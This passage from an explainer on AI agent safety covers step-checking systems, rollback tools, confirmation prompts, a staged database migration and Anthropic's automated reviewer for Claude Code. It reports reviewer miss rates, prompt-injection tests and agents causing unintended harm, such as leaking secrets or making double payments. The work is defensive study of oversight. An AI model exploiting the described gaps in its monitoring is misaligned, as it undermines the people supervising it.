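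Checking an agent's steps together matters because each step can look harmless by itself. An agent investigating an outage has good reasons to read the logs, summarise them and message the team, but the message may contain a password from the logs.

The developers tested Cordon on 45 workflows, and without protection the agent caused harm in all of them. Adapted versions of existing safeguards prevented the harm in 14 workflows, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. The developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

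Cordon still needed human decisions. When the experimenters approved every request, the 45 workflows required 45 approvals, and the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Waiting for these approvals was safe because they came before the risky effects took place. Cordon also covers only actions that pass through it, so an unsupported plugin could still change something directly.

### Undoing changes

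Some mistakes will get through any review, so it helps to be able to reverse them. Programmers often rely on Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, but it doesn't record everything an agent may change. In tests where an agent had deliberately made a mess, a simple Git restore left a median of 73 differences from the original files, and the agent couldn't resume its work in any of 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up allowed it to resume in 12. Cordon's rollback worked in all 15 and took about four milliseconds.

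Undo can also make agents more capable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier checkpoint, restoring their files and conversation history, and gives them notes on what went wrong. Agents completed more of 82 engineering tasks this way than by carrying on or starting again. Companies therefore have a reason to build undo even if they don't care much about safety. But AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the agent's workspace, such as a request sent to another company's server.

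Reversing changes on other people's systems is much harder. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reported that researchers could describe ways to restore an agent's earlier state but couldn't say whether any worked under realistic faults. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, have since tested how agents recover on their own. They ran each task once normally and once with a fault.

In the main test, the server made the requested change but its confirmation never reached the agent. Two small models completed 83.5% of the runs without this fault. When the fault was added to the runs they could complete, they succeeded 46.7% of the time. In many runs, the models tried again and made the change twice, which could mean charging a customer twice.

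A further test with two newer commercial models, on four of the tasks, shows that the timing of the fault matters a great deal.

| When the fault happened | Recovered by retrying | Recovered by checking first, then retrying |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation arrived | 43% | 75% |

All the successes in the middle row came from one task. In the other three tasks, including a database migration, no agent recovered from stopping halfway.

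Making every server able to recognise and ignore a repeated request solved most of the lost-confirmation problem. The commercial models recovered in 97% of runs across all 12 tasks, compared with 33% when only some servers could do this. This is a good example of the Level 4 approach, because a retry is harmless even if the agent is careless.

UndoBench shows that agents are bad at improvising repairs, so engineers should prepare backups or reversal steps before the agent starts. UndoBench didn't test whether such preparations work.

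Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a security analysis of five agent toolkits in which rollbacks led to failures such as a double payment. If an agent returns to a checkpoint from before it paid a bill, its restored record doesn't include the payment, so it may pay again.

### Fewer questions, asked earlier

Even with staging and undo, designers must still decide which actions a person should approve. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SABER* that an agent should ask only before an action that changes something, such as cancelling a booking. In the airline and retail tasks they studied, only 14 to 18% of an agent's steps changed anything, and the rest gathered information.

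Cuadron and colleagues compared agents' runs with correct ones. Each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 55 to 96%, depending on the model and the type of task, compared with 1 to 19% for information-gathering steps. Some of this gap is automatic, because the benchmark measures success largely by the final contents of the database, which lookups don't change.

SABER, a safeguard for AI agents, asks the user to confirm each state-changing action, which interrupts about one turn in six. It also reminds the agent of the relevant rules before it acts and removes old material from the conversation. On a corrected set of airline tasks, the model Qwen3-Thinking succeeded 58% of the time without SABER, 69% with confirmations but no reminders, and 79% with both. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5 improved from 79% to 82% on these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly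 worse with SABER on the retail tasks.

The "user" who confirmed the actions was another AI model. The results suggest that confirmation helps if someone answers carefully, but they don't show that people will. One turn in six is still often enough to cause approval fatigue.

A company can reduce the number of questions further by having a person approve the agent's plan before work starts. The agent hasn't changed anything yet, so the decision can wait, and Claude Code's users already push back on plans much more often than on single commands. However, agents discover many problems only once they are working, and a plan can't cover those. Approval also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow the plan.

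The company can deal with both problems by turning the plan into permissions. If the plan mentions two database tables, the software should let the agent change only those two. An agent that needs to change a third must ask first. Ordinary software can also refuse invalid or ambiguous commands, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) proposes, but this check can't detect whether a valid command is what the user wanted.

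### One database migration, two designs

Suppose the shop keeps each customer's address in a single column and wants to split it into street, town and postcode. The agent needs 60 commands, ten of which change something.

The developer gets 60 prompts if she approves every step and ten if she approves only the changes. These changes include adding the new fields to the live database, copying the addresses, switching the shop's software to the new fields and deleting the old column. Most of these prompts can wait. But if the agent switches the software and then finds that 300 addresses didn't copy, those customers can't check out until the developer decides what to do. She may be in a meeting, and the urgent prompt looks just like the other nine.

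A staged design keeps the old column working until the end.

1. The developer agrees a plan with the agent, including the error rate at which the software should switch back to the old column.
2. The agent writes and tests the migration on a copy of the database. It has no permission to change the live one.
3. Once she approves the release, ordinary deployment software adds the new fields to the live database and copies the addresses into them. The shop saves every new address in both places but still reads from the old column.
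4. If the two versions match, the software starts reading the new fields, at first for 5% of customers. If errors exceed the agreed limit, it switches back by itself.
5. The shop keeps the old column for a month before deleting it.

The developer still has five decisions to make.

| Decision | If she doesn't answer |
|---|---|
| Approve the plan and its limits | Work doesn't start |
| Decide what to do about 300 addresses with no postcode | The copy waits, and the shop runs as before |
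| Approve the release | The shop stays on the old column |
| Find out why the software switched back | Customers continue using the old column |
| Approve deleting the old column | The shop pays to store some data it doesn't need |

None of these decisions is urgent. The 300 awkward addresses come up in both designs, but in this one they come up in the copy, where they can't stop anyone from checking out.

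The staged design can still fail without alerting anyone. If the agent puts flat numbers in the wrong field, for example, the addresses still look valid, so the recorded error rate stays at zero and the software doesn't switch back. The shop may notice only when parcels go missing, and then somebody has to stop the next deliveries quickly. Like a Level 3 car that misreads the road, the system needs rescue because it hasn't detected its own failure.

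A person could check for such errors before the release, when there is plenty of time. If one address in 20 is wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one wrong address, though the person checking still has to notice it.

### Automated review in Claude Code

Anthropic's auto mode instead has software make most of the supervisor's decisions. It lets Claude Code, without a check, read and search files and edit those inside the project folder, where version control can usually reverse the changes. It also allows actions that match a user's narrow standing rules. A second AI model checks everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

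The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It has more than 20 default rules for what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off security logs. It can allow some of these actions if the user has clearly asked for them. Anthropic designed it never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

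In an artificial test, auto mode blocked far more planted dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged for review, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

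These percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. Then 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would do slightly worse overall. Auto mode could have more flagged sessions if, for example, the systems flagged many in which it had blocked something. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of either kind its systems flagged.

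Users also chose which mode to use, and they may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on) and checks each action himself. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if their reviewers are careful. But auto-mode sessions may run longer, giving the agent more chances to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. The comparison is mildly encouraging, but the experiment with planted commands is better evidence because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands.

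Auto mode still makes mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it missed about nine (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could often correct this kind of mistake at once, because she knows what she meant.

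Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded to Anthropic's announcement on his blog the next day. He accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got past it. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads.

Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test such attacks. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack that looks like routine setup work. The sample of scenarios is also fairly small. Even if 4% of similar scenarios could succeed, a sample of 72 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

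Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Where practical, this is stronger protection than automated review because it still works when the checking model is wrong. But many agents need some dangerous access to do their jobs, and automated review is useful in those cases. Some of Anthropic's customers combine access limits with automated review. Gusto gives agents narrow permissions, and engineers at Nuro ban the most dangerous commands.

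### When automated review hands back control

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so three blocks in a row are unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the agent is doing something dangerous or the checking model is misjudging the task.

The user then has to work out which. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The user may therefore not have looked at the work for hours, and is probably out of practice at reviewing commands. This recreates the Level 3 handover, except that the agent waits for an answer. The user can take ten minutes to understand the situation, unless the agent has stopped halfway through a change.

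The fallback doesn't make the user take those ten minutes, though. Many of the prompts that follow will be for harmless commands, and the user may go back to approving them by reflex. It would be better to stop the task, keep the unfinished work, and show the user what auto mode blocked and why. She could then decide whether the agent should continue before she approves anything else.

### What these designs cost

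Restrictions can make agents less useful. Zhuang and colleagues also tried a safety model that could reject any action before the agent took it. GPT-5.4 completed markedly fewer tasks with the safety model, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed about the same number either way.

A company can't avoid this drawback by restricting agents only during tasks that sound dangerous. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study that found 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues. More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was doing the everyday work of fixing bugs or setting up software.

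Some actions also can't be undone. An outbox can delay an email, but the sender can't take it back once the recipient has read it. A company can refund a mistaken payment, but the customer may have missed their rent in the meantime. Holding these actions for review is often the best protection available, though sometimes the delay also does harm, as when a bank needs to warn a customer about fraud.

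Finally, people learn less about the work. In the staged migration, the developer makes five decisions and may never see most of the 60 commands. If the automatic switch back to the old column fails, she will have to repair a system she barely knows, which is the same problem Bainbridge described. The developer should at least rehearse the reversal on the copy before the release.

### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

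Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even though its own testers did badly. The advice can still make sense because a developer who approves two releases a month can spend half an hour on each and has a strong reason to get them right.

She may also have information that neither the agent nor the checking model can get, such as how other departments use the data. The same applies to messages. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. The engineer at Nuro also checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

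Nobody has shown that people review these rare decisions well. Even a developer with plenty of time may trust a tidy set of test results too much. Human approval should therefore supplement the automated checks and the ability to undo changes, not replace them. If she approves the deletion of the old address column without thinking, the shop can still recover from a tested backup.
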